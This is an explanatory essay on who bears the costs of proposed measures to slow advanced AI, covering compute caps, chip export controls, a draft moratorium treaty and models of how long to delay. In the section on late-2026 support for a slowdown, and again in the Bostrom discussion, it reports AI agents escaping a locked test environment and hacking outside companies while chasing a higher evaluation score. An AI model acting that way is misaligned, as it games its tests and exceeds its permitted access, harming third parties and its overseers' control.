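# Who Bears the Costs of Extreme Measures to Reduce Risk from Advanced AI

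## The measures proposed and what it means to bear their cost

Advanced AI means systems well beyond today's, including superintelligence, which is AI much more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some researchers and public figures think such systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity. To prevent this, they propose drastic measures, such as tracking the chips that AI runs on, capping the size of models that anyone may train, or halting development outright. The costs of these measures often fall on people who had no part in creating the risk. A university might have to move its chips into a monitored building, and a country that has never trained a large model might have to admit foreign inspectors.

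### Why some people want drastic measures and others don't

An automated process, rather than a programmer, shapes a modern AI's behaviour by adjusting hundreds of billions of numbers until the system does well in training. Nobody can yet predict from those numbers what the system will do in new situations. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that developers are not on track to fix this before someone builds superintelligence, and that humanity could not recover from a failure at that level. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit.) They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. Most respondents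 therefore put the chance below 10%, but Scher and colleagues reply that nuclear regulators already act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

On this view, caution by one country does little to reduce the risk, because other countries keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. For this reason, the stronger proposals tend to be compulsory and international, and they affect many people who aren't building anything dangerous.

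Some opponents of a halt accept that the danger is real. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25%. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) treats the risk as something developers can reduce, and calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, especially in medicine, and that the right choices can make the risks "very small".

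### From reporting requirements to mass surveillance

The mildest measure is reporting, in which developers tell a government or the public what a model can do, how they tested it and what has gone wrong. US states have made a start. In a September 2026 statement, the lawmakers behind three state laws on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) urged the companies to go further and agree on a common pace (New York State Assembly, 2026). At the federal level, the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that, as of early December, there were no new laws and no real enforcement.

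Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI systems. Under compute monitoring, authorities would track where the chips are, who uses them and for what kind of work. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) found that following chip shipments and inspecting data centres need no new technology, but that chips that securely report their own location did not exist even as working prototypes. An international monitoring system remains a proposal.

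Export controls on chips are already in force. By 2025, American rules on AI chips and chipmaking machines covered dozens of countries, and Amodei wants Congress to pass three more bills, the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills (Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

A compute cap is a legal limit on how much compute anyone may use to train one AI system. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the calculations performed in a training run. Caps are also still only proposals. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) studies how states could raise a cap in steps as they meet agreed conditions. Finke also points out that developers can keep improving models under any cap by using better data and algorithms. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about threefold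 each year.

People propose banning research partly because better algorithms let fewer chips do the same work. Suppose a government exempts clusters of up to 16 top-end chips from monitoring. If algorithms improve threefold a year, keeping the same assurance would mean cutting the exemption to about five chips after one year, about two after the second, and less than one after the third, when the government would have to start monitoring ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but would still do it, partly to avoid the need for such extensive monitoring.

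A moratorium halts a defined kind of AI development, for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. Tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly backs it. Neither the US nor China has adopted the idea. (House Democrats were warming to a moratorium in July 2026, according to Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, but theirs concerned data centres, which is a narrower thing.)

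The most extreme measure is surveillance of whole populations, intended for a world in which one person with a laptop could build something catastrophic. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has described what it might look like. The backers of the measures above don't ask for it, but Barnett and colleagues list tracking where key researchers are and limiting the sale of gaming chips and home computers, though they hope home computers can stay exempt.

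### Who wanted a slower pace in late 2026

Support for slowing AI development grew quickly within AI companies. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause or slowdown, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents, trying to score higher on a security evaluation, had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two outside companies. OpenAI paused its model training, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, began talking about pacing development so that society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

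A week later, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This is a fairly modest request. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted mechanisms ready for later and did not ask for a slowdown now. The next day, Nolan (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatories in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. By 2 August there were 1,324, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Willison (2026).

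In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) asked for a slowdown so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Part 2 of Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a training run or a release. A company that finished a much stronger model could not use it to help build the next one for perhaps 60 to 90 days. The same day, OpenAI's founders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans.

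Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated how much the waiting period would delay automation, using a forecasting model at the AI Futures Project, a research group. If the rule began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement (a generous assumption), full automation of AI research would arrive about two months later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work three and a half to five months later. These are medians of wide distributions. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, which would require a deal with China, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while negotiating one. Anthropic's own first step, a 14-day wait, is smaller than the rule Lifland modeled. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the plan to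 slowing down a little while driving near the edge of a canyon in thick fog, when the only safe thing is to stop.

David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules whose fixed costs big labs can absorb and small firms can't. Whether small firms would face those costs depends largely on the law's scope. Amodei writes about frontier companies, and a law with a high enough threshold would exempt small custom models. But as VandeHei and Allen note, safety advocates also worry about small models, especially downloadable ones, so the threshold might not stay high. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to list its shares. If every company slowed down together, Anthropic would keep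 its lead.

### The most detailed proposal for a halt

Scher and colleagues have written out a moratorium as a treaty, article by article. The US and China would lead a coalition of states through an Executive Council, whose members would each hold a veto and would also fund the regime. The limits on training are:

- Above 10^24 FLOP, nobody may train a new model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must hand over code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site.
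- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without oversight.
- People may go on using models that predate the agreement, but may not train them further with more than 10^23 FLOP.

The upper limit of 10^24 FLOP is low enough that between 50 and 100 models had passed it by the middle of 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art that year, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues chose the limit to leave a buffer against better algorithms, and they describe all their numbers as best guesses.

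Owners of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have 120 days to place it in a declared, monitored site. (An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip; 16 of them cost around $500,000 in 2025.) The number 16 comes from the training limits. Under realistic but optimistic assumptions, an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second, so 16 of them perform about 1.6 × 10^16. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the limit could therefore evade the monitoring rule, which starts at 10^22 FLOP, with about a week of training, but would need about two years to reach the ban at 10^24.

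Large data centres would stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller owners might have to ship their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. States would ban research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, into training spread across multiple sites, and into better AI chips. Work on specific applications such as drug discovery could continue. Members would first impose sanctions on violators, including countries that never signed, and could as a last resort use sabotage or military strikes against AI hardware. These measures might last for decades.

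### Four kinds of cost, and who ends up with them

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would forgo useful AI, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, give up the American lead, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Money spent is the simplest kind of cost and includes inspectors' salaries, cameras, and the expense of moving chips. Benefits forgone are those that come later or never, such as a drug that AI would have helped to find. Nobody is billed for them, so their size has to be estimated from the effects of delay. Freedom lost covers what people may no longer do, or may no longer do unobserved. A researcher who can't publish a training method bears this cost even on full salary. Relative position lost is about rank. Finke puts the US about seven months ahead of China, a lead that would shrink or disappear if both had to stay under the same cap. One side's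 loss is the other's gain, so the total across the world may be zero, but the loss could still cause a treaty to fail.

The four kinds of cost overlap a little. A fall in a chipmaker's share price largely reflects the future profits investors expect it to lose, so adding the two together counts the same loss twice.

Then there is incidence: who ends up bearing a cost, as distinct from who is legally required to pay it. Take a data centre that rents out AI chips at $2 an hour, and suppose the government charges the owner an inspection fee of 20 cents per chip-hour. The owner pays the government. But if the renters have nowhere else to go, the owner can charge $2.20, and a hospital that rents chips to read X-rays bears its share of the fee. If an uninspected rival across the border still charges $2, the owner has to absorb the fee or take it out of the staff's wages. In a competitive market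 the renters' share is roughly

e_s / (e_s + e_d)

where e_s and e_d are the percentages by which supply and demand respond to a 1% change in price. With e_s = 3 and e_d = 1, renters bear three-quarters of the fee, or 15 cents. Whichever side finds it harder to walk away pays more.

Fixed costs fall more heavily on small companies. A $5 million audit takes 0.05% of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but half for one that brings in $10 million. If the small company closes, the large one may win its customers and gain overall, even after paying for its own audit. Sacks's complaint is essentially about who ultimately bears the cost.

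### Compared with what?

None of these costs has a size until someone says what would have happened otherwise. That comparison situation is the baseline. Suppose that without a halt AI causes a catastrophe with probability p, at a loss of L, and otherwise brings benefits worth D that a halt would have withheld. Suppose also that the halt removes the danger entirely. Then the net cost of the halt is

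(1 − p)D − pL

The halt's expected value rises from a loss of D when p is zero to a gain of nearly L when p is close to one. It breaks even at p = D/(D + L), which is a 1% chance of catastrophe if the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as the delay. A halt that removes only part of the danger needs a higher p to break even, and Scher and colleagues admit that their proposed halt might fail.

Much of the disagreement over pacing is about how safe development would be without a pause. Amodei compares a pause with careful development by companies in democracies, and by that comparison a pause gives up a lot for a small reduction in risk. Lifland doesn't believe that developers are just a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, so to him the same pause seems to give up little for the reduction in risk.

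The loss of freedom also depends on the baseline. Scher and colleagues grant that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers, but they expect less risk of authoritarianism with the agreement than without it, because on the current path perhaps one to ten people would control superintelligence. Compared with life in 2026, though, a researcher who has to sit through inspectors' interviews has lost some freedom.

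The choice of baseline also affects how much compensation anyone can claim. The owner of an idled data centre has lost years of profit if AI would otherwise have progressed safely, but far less if catastrophe was likely, since most of that profit would probably never have been earned.

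## What a delay costs people now alive and people not yet born

A delay in advanced AI could shorten some people's lives. If a safe superintelligence would cure most diseases and reverse ageing, anyone who dies before it arrives misses those cures, while anyone who outlives the delay may get them at less risk. Lifland expects Amodei's waiting period to delay the automation of AI research by two months. About 170,000 people die every day, so some 10 million die in even that short a time. People not yet born have a different interest, because they can't die during the delay but will never exist if AI kills everyone.

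In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out the costs of delay on a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves the impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might be born, for later work. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness. The patient has to decide whether to have the operation and whether to wait for a better surgeon.

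### Launching now or never

Suppose the only choice is between launching superintelligence today, with probability p that everyone dies at once, and never launching it. Let L0 be the average number of years people have left without it, and L1 the number they can expect if the launch goes well. Launching raises life expectancy if (1 − p)L1 is greater than L0, which means

p < 1 − L0/L1

Bostrom calculates L0 by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding to 40 years. For L1, he assumes medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, which is 0.05–0.08% a year. At 0.07% a year, people would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

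This result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the break-even risk would be 33%. The 97% is also only the risk above which superintelligence would no longer raise average life expectancy, and Bostrom writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### How long to wait for a safer launch

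In practice people could also launch later, after more safety work. In Bostrom's timing model, people die at a rate m0 of 1/40 a year before the launch and m1 of 1/1,400 a year after a successful one. The chance of catastrophe starts at p0 and shrinks at a steady rate r. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk of catastrophe falls faster than people die off, and the best delay is

t = (1/r) × ln[ p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

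or zero if that comes out negative. Take a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, which makes r about 0.105. The fraction inside the brackets is about 1.07, and the best delay is eight months. If the risk starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, and if it starts at 5%, the best choice is to launch at once.

Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk halves every year, even an 80% risk calls for less than five years of waiting. If it falls by only 0.1% a year, waiting achieves so little that launching at once is best even at 80%. The long delays lie in between: for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the formula gives about 31 years. (The paper's table has 14.3 years there, which looks like a slip.)

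The model overstates how many people a short delay would kill. It assumes a constant death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. The actual rate is lower because most people are young and won't die soon. Using 0.8% instead of 2.5% lengthens the best delay for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year from eight months to roughly 11 years. The best delay would actually be somewhat shorter than that, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age.

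One of Bostrom's refinements is discounting, which means counting a year of life for less the further off it is. At a discount rate of 3% a year, 1,400 expected years count as about 33, and 40 expected years count as about 18, so the break-even risk in the now-or-never choice falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life today, the break-even risk rises to about 72%.

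Another refinement accounts for the diminishing value of extra years. Ten more years mean more to someone who would otherwise live to 30 than to someone who would otherwise live to 1,390, and few people would bet their lives on a coin flip to double the years they have left. Bostrom uses a typical figure from health economics, by which doubling a life's discounted worth makes it about 67% more valuable to the person living it.

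The table gives his best delays when the risk falls by a tenth each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumptions | 5% initial risk | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% annual discount | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
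| Diminishing returns to extra life | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

After these delays, the chance of catastrophe on the launch date is still 18–21% in the bottom row when the initial risk is 20% or more.

The timing of a pause also matters. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest after developers have built the system but before they release it widely, because researchers can then study the actual system. He supposes that risk falls at 70% a year for the first few months, then at 25% for a year, and slowly after that. At those rates, someone facing a 20% or 50% risk at that stage should wait about 1.3 years. If he is right, a moratorium that starts years before the dangerous system exists loses as many lives per year as a later pause and improves safety less. But these rates are guesses, and a late pause only helps if the lab can contain the system it is studying, which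 OpenAI failed to do in July 2026.

### Why the old, the ill and the poor have more to lose by waiting

A healthy 20-year-old can wait ten years for a safer launch at little personal risk, but an 85-year-old or a 40-year-old with an untreatable cancer probably can't. Bostrom adds that people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. So the old, the sick and the poor should prefer an earlier date than people who are comfortable and secure.

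Many economists and philosophers accept prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Prioritarianism favors a shorter delay because it gives extra weight to the people whom waiting would harm most. The younger populations of poor countries don't seem to offset this effect. Bostrom notes that people in rich countries still have more years left to live on average, although the age difference narrows the gap.

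The effect of age is less clear because it depends on what counts as being badly off. If it means having few years left, old people get extra weight and the best delay becomes shorter. If everyone is owed about 70 years and later years add little, the young risk missing out and the best delay becomes much longer. Bostrom calls this second idea the "full cup" view and rejects it, arguing that people think little of life after 70 because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, most of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

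The people who decide when to launch will probably not be very old or very sick, so a delay of decades may suit them. Bostrom warns that when the delay ends, a new group of healthy decision-makers may have their own reasons to postpone the launch again.

### Objections to counting only life expectancy

Nobody has shown that superintelligence would stop ageing, and other research might do so first. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, they could wait 50 years for superintelligence and run a smaller risk of dying before it arrives than they now would by waiting ten years. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is.

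Critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* have objected most to its omission of future people. One commenter in the online discussion argued that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think the person-affecting view is correct all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated ethics, and thinks it worth working out what each part implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they served living citizens than all possible future people, since they spend far less on nuclear waste and climate change than on services for the current population.

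Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that most people don't want what the model maximises. He expects that an ordinary person wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. This is a guess, and a commenter in the same online discussion cited some evidence that points the other way, from a survey by Schubert and colleagues. When asked the question in its plainest form, people in that survey did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. Häggström also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, a condition Bostrom doesn't discuss.

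People also care about their families, so grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake. Bostrom replies that younger people might accept an earlier one for their parents' sake, so the two roughly cancel out. That reply works for relatives who are already alive, but it doesn't cover a wish for one's children to have descendants, or for the world to go on. Bostrom says such wishes belong in an analysis of extinction risk, which he has set aside. This largely concedes the objection, because people who want humanity to continue would choose a longer delay than the one that maximises their life expectancy.

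The argument that an early launch would help the poor assumes that they would receive the benefits. Suppose the new medicine reached only half the world. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 720 years, and the break-even risk would still be 94%. But the people it didn't reach would have 40 years left either way, so for them no added risk would be worth taking. Who receives the benefits may matter more to the poor than the launch date. Bostrom recognises that citizens of the country that leads in AI might benefit more than others, but treats the question as outside the paper's scope.

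### What safety is worth in money

The economist Charles Jones weighs the trade-off by what people would pay to stay alive. His earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), imagines AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. Extra income matters less to people as they get richer, and if this effect is strong, growth alone justifies little risk. Extra years of life don't lose value in the same way, so Jones finds that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model so that the economy can grow without advanced AI and society can pause for safety work. Both changes weaken the case for accepting high risks.

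In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will develop AI and asks how much safety is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of average income. By comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's output during Covid-19, when they faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

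In the model, a typical person splits their income between consumption and reducing a single extinction risk, which strikes after about ten years. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, δ is the risk itself, and V is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. V is about 180, which is $10 million divided by average annual consumption of $56,000. With a cautious η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.018, so people should spend about 1.8% of GDP.

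Jones's main calculation assumes that spending could remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimum is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%. He also ran 10 million simulations that varied the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The average optimum was 8.1% of GDP a year, though in a third of the runs the optimum was to spend nothing.

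These numbers look too high. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs an average American about $88,000 in consumption. Cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point, with lives valued at $10 million, is worth about $33,000. The problem seems to be that the model's equation compares ten years of risk reduction with only one year of spending. If the cost counts in all ten years, optimal spending with the same inputs is zero until the risk exceeds about 2.4%. The broader conclusion still holds if the risk is as high as many researchers think. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the corrected optimum is about 8% of GDP a year.

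### The stake of future generations

Counting even one future generation changes these results a lot. In one version of Jones's model, people also care about a future generation as large as the present one, and each of its lives is worth twice the remaining life of an average adult today. Optimal spending then rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. When all ten years of cost are counted, it rises from zero to just under 3%.

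But humanity could last for many thousands of generations, in which case a five-year delay would lose only a tiny fraction of what extinction would. If humanity would otherwise survive for a million years, all equally valuable, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about five in a million. Bostrom used to be the best-known defender of this kind of reasoning. Häggström recalls Bostrom's 2013 argument that cutting extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

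In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley object that giving future generations that much weight would require the present one to accept extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, and they argue that democratic governments can't base policy on that. They would rather rely on ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which they think already supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes. Jones agrees. A government deciding whether to delay may therefore have to justify its decision mainly by the interests of living people, and those interests differ from person to person.

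### Who gains and who loses from a five-year delay

Suppose a launch today carries a risk p0, a launch in five years carries a smaller risk p1, and a successful launch gives everyone the same very long life. Let q be a person's chance of dying during the five years. The delay improves that person's chance of reaching the long life if

(1 − q)(1 − p1) > 1 − p0

The table assumes that the risk falls by a tenth each year. The ages are rough ones for a country like the United States.

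| Risk today | Risk in five years | The delay helps people whose chance of dying in that time is below | Approximate age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 2% | late forties |
| 20% | 12% | 9% | late sixties |
| 50% | 30% | 29% | about 80 |

On Bostrom's own person-affecting view, most people now alive gain from waiting five years if the risk starts at 20% and falls this fast. Those who lose are mostly elderly or seriously ill, and whether the gains of the many can justify their losses is a moral question. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the age above which people lose by waiting drops to about 40, so far more people lose. On the "full cup" view, nearly everyone under 70 gains from a delay that makes the launch much safer, and people over 70 have little at stake.

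Income matters less directly. Poor people tend to die younger, so at any given age more of them would lose from a delay, if the new medicine would have reached them promptly. People whom the medicine would never have reached gain from any reduction in the risk from AI.

Jones values a life at $10 million, so a five-year delay that removed one percentage point of risk would be worth up to $20,000 a year to the average American, just under a quarter of average income. The delay is worthwhile only if that exceeds all the losses it causes, including lost jobs, lost investment and the deaths that AI would have prevented. About 4% of the world's population will die in the next five years. If AI could have saved a quarter of them, the delay would lead to as many deaths as a one-point cut in risk would prevent. Most of those people would be old, though, and Jones values a life less when fewer years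 remain.

Future generations gain from almost any delay that makes extinction less likely, as long as the delay ends. If it became a permanent ban, they would survive but never get the benefits of superintelligence, and over thousands of generations that could be the largest loss.

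## How limits on chips and training divide costs between countries

What people lose from a delay also depends on where they live. The United States and China have companies that train frontier models. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make the chips, or the machines that produce them. Malaysia and its neighbours rent out land, power and buildings for data centres, and most of the world mainly uses AI made elsewhere. A rule from one government can cost money in all of these places, because companies in several countries are needed to make a single AI chip and put it to work.

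### Where the compute is

Konstantin Pilz and colleagues compiled a large public dataset of AI supercomputers, in which the US had about 75% of the computing power in March 2025, China about 15%, and all other countries about 10%. The dataset covers perhaps 10–20% of the world's total. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) cites a much lower figure from the Tony Blair Institute, which put the US and China's combined share of the most advanced chips at nearly half. Both figures are old by the standards of AI, and the gap between them suggests that nobody has a very good count. There is less doubt that Africa has little capacity. It has about 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data-centre capacity, according to the same paper.

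Chips located in one country may be used by a company in another. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) carries a New York Times report that the firm Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by Malaysia's YTL. Whether those chips count as Malaysia's or China's depends on whether they are counted by location or by use.

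### How the cost travels

Suppose a new rule stops Alibaba from using the chips in Johor. Alibaba then trains its next model later, or pays more to train it elsewhere. Speedmatrix loses a customer and YTL may lose a tenant. If they can't find others at the same price, somebody cancels the next order of chips, and companies further up the supply chain lose sales too.

That chain depends on a few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors. Two or three companies, mostly South Korean, dominate the specialized memory that AI chips need. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

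Suppose the cancelled orders total $10 billion, of which the American designer would have kept $7 billion, with $2 billion going to Taiwan and $1 billion to South Korea (these shares are invented). The US loses 3.5 times as much as Taiwan in dollars, but its economy is about 35 times as large, so Taiwan loses ten times as much relative to its economy.

The Netherlands, home to the chip-machine maker ASML, could lose heavily even if chip production only stopped growing. A factory with 100 machines might replace five a year and buy another 20 to expand. If it stopped expanding, its orders would fall from 25 machines to five, a drop of 80%, although it would make as many chips as before. ASML's machines are also used to make phone and computer chips, which would reduce the loss.

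Countries that import their AI are affected later, through the price and quality of the models they can get. The Business Times describes low cost as a key advantage of Chinese developers. If those developers slow down, then even though no rule mentions Kenya, a hospital there that would have used a cheap Chinese model could have to pay more or use a worse one.

When a rule shuts out one group of renters, others gain because more chips are available to them and rents should fall. Nvidia's B300 chip cost $7.72 an hour to rent at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 in late November, when Asian data centres were already looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. At the lower price, a start-up that rents 100 of these chips around the clock saves about $460,000 a year. The Business Times doesn't explain the drop, though, and it could have other causes.

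Unlike an export control, a compute cap removes one reason to own chips. If a developer would have spent $4 billion on chips for training and $6 billion on chips for running finished models, a strict cap would put the training spending at risk but would leave most of the spending on running models unaffected. The developer's home country also gives up whatever it would have earned from better models. But it saves the cost of training them, and its rivals can't overtake it as long as they obey the same cap.

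### The Diffusion Rule and the countries in the middle

American export controls offer some evidence of how limits on chips divide costs between countries. Their purpose is national security, mainly keeping China from using American chips to build the best AI. A safety treaty would probably need China as a partner, so the controls don't show how one would be run.

The most ambitious of these controls never took effect. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the whole world into three tiers:

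- Eighteen close allies, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, could buy chips with few limits.
- Most other countries, from Poland and Switzerland to India and Kenya, had a default national allowance of roughly 50,000 top-end chips through 2027. A government could double it by signing a security agreement with Washington.
- About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China and Russia, could buy almost none.

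Large American cloud companies could build beyond a country's allowance, but could put no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one middle-tier country.

The same allowance of 50,000 chips came to about 4,700 per million people in Portugal and 34 per million in India. It would not have constrained most poor countries at first, since they had far fewer chips than that. Countries with big plans, such as India and Malaysia, had the most to lose.

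American chip companies warned that foreign competitors would take their markets because of the rule. The European Commission objected that it restricted some EU members and not others. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Most of the rule remained in the regulations until November 2026. The episode shows only who expected to bear the costs, but that expectation was enough to provoke opposition. Most countries in the middle tier had never trained a frontier model, yet they would have borne much of the cost of an attempt to contain China.

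### The November 2026 rule on remote access

China could still rent access to chips it couldn't buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aimed to stop China from doing this through data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November.

Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another arms-embargoed country. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the precision of its arithmetic. An H100 scores 15,824, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, which cost roughly $24 million at 2025 prices. Data centres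 that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) quotes the American justification, a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" to places that may not have the chips. But qualifying buyers with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster. So a Malaysian company in Johor needs a licence for chips that a qualifying American company next door can receive without one, as long as the seller reports the sale. Over time, that should move business from local owners to American ones, even if total compute in Malaysia doesn't change.

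South-east Asia had attracted investment from both sides because it was willing to deal with both, according to Wen (*US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test*, 2026). Malaysia alone has drawn nearly $100 billion since 2021 as a data-centre hub, and analysts warn that growth could slow (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). Garekar writes that a crackdown could "snuff out" the regional boom (*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, 2026). Singapore's government replied that it doesn't condone companies using their association with the country to get round other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Neither Malaysia's nor Singapore's government wrote the US rules. The owners of land and buildings are likely to bear more of the cost than the owners of chips, because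 a half-built data centre with its own power line can't be moved to another country as chips can.

Reports of the effects on Chinese developers come from unnamed sources and are mostly forecasts. Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all its overseas compute. Z.AI had hoped to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it into 2027.

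The rule is only partly to blame for this. GLM-5.5 was already late, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had got better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Those private safeguards would slow Z.AI even if it had all the chips it wanted. Z.AI has also partly got around the rule with GLM-5.4, which it released on 23 November. The model has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models three or four times its size. If that is right, the rule harms China less than it first appears to, and also achieves less.

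Malaysia might fare better under a safety treaty. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, a Malaysian data centre could run existing models for Chinese customers if inspectors could check that it wasn't training new ones. The centre would lose some training business but could keep customers on both sides.

### Chips for members, and a presumption of denial for outsiders

Scher and colleagues would use access to chips to get countries to join their treaty and to keep outsiders from building superintelligence. The table sets out the trade rules in their draft.

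| What a member wants to supply | To another member | To a country outside |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Approval is the default; authorities track each sale | Refusal is the default |
| Machines for making AI chips | Every Executive Council member must agree | Refusal is the default |
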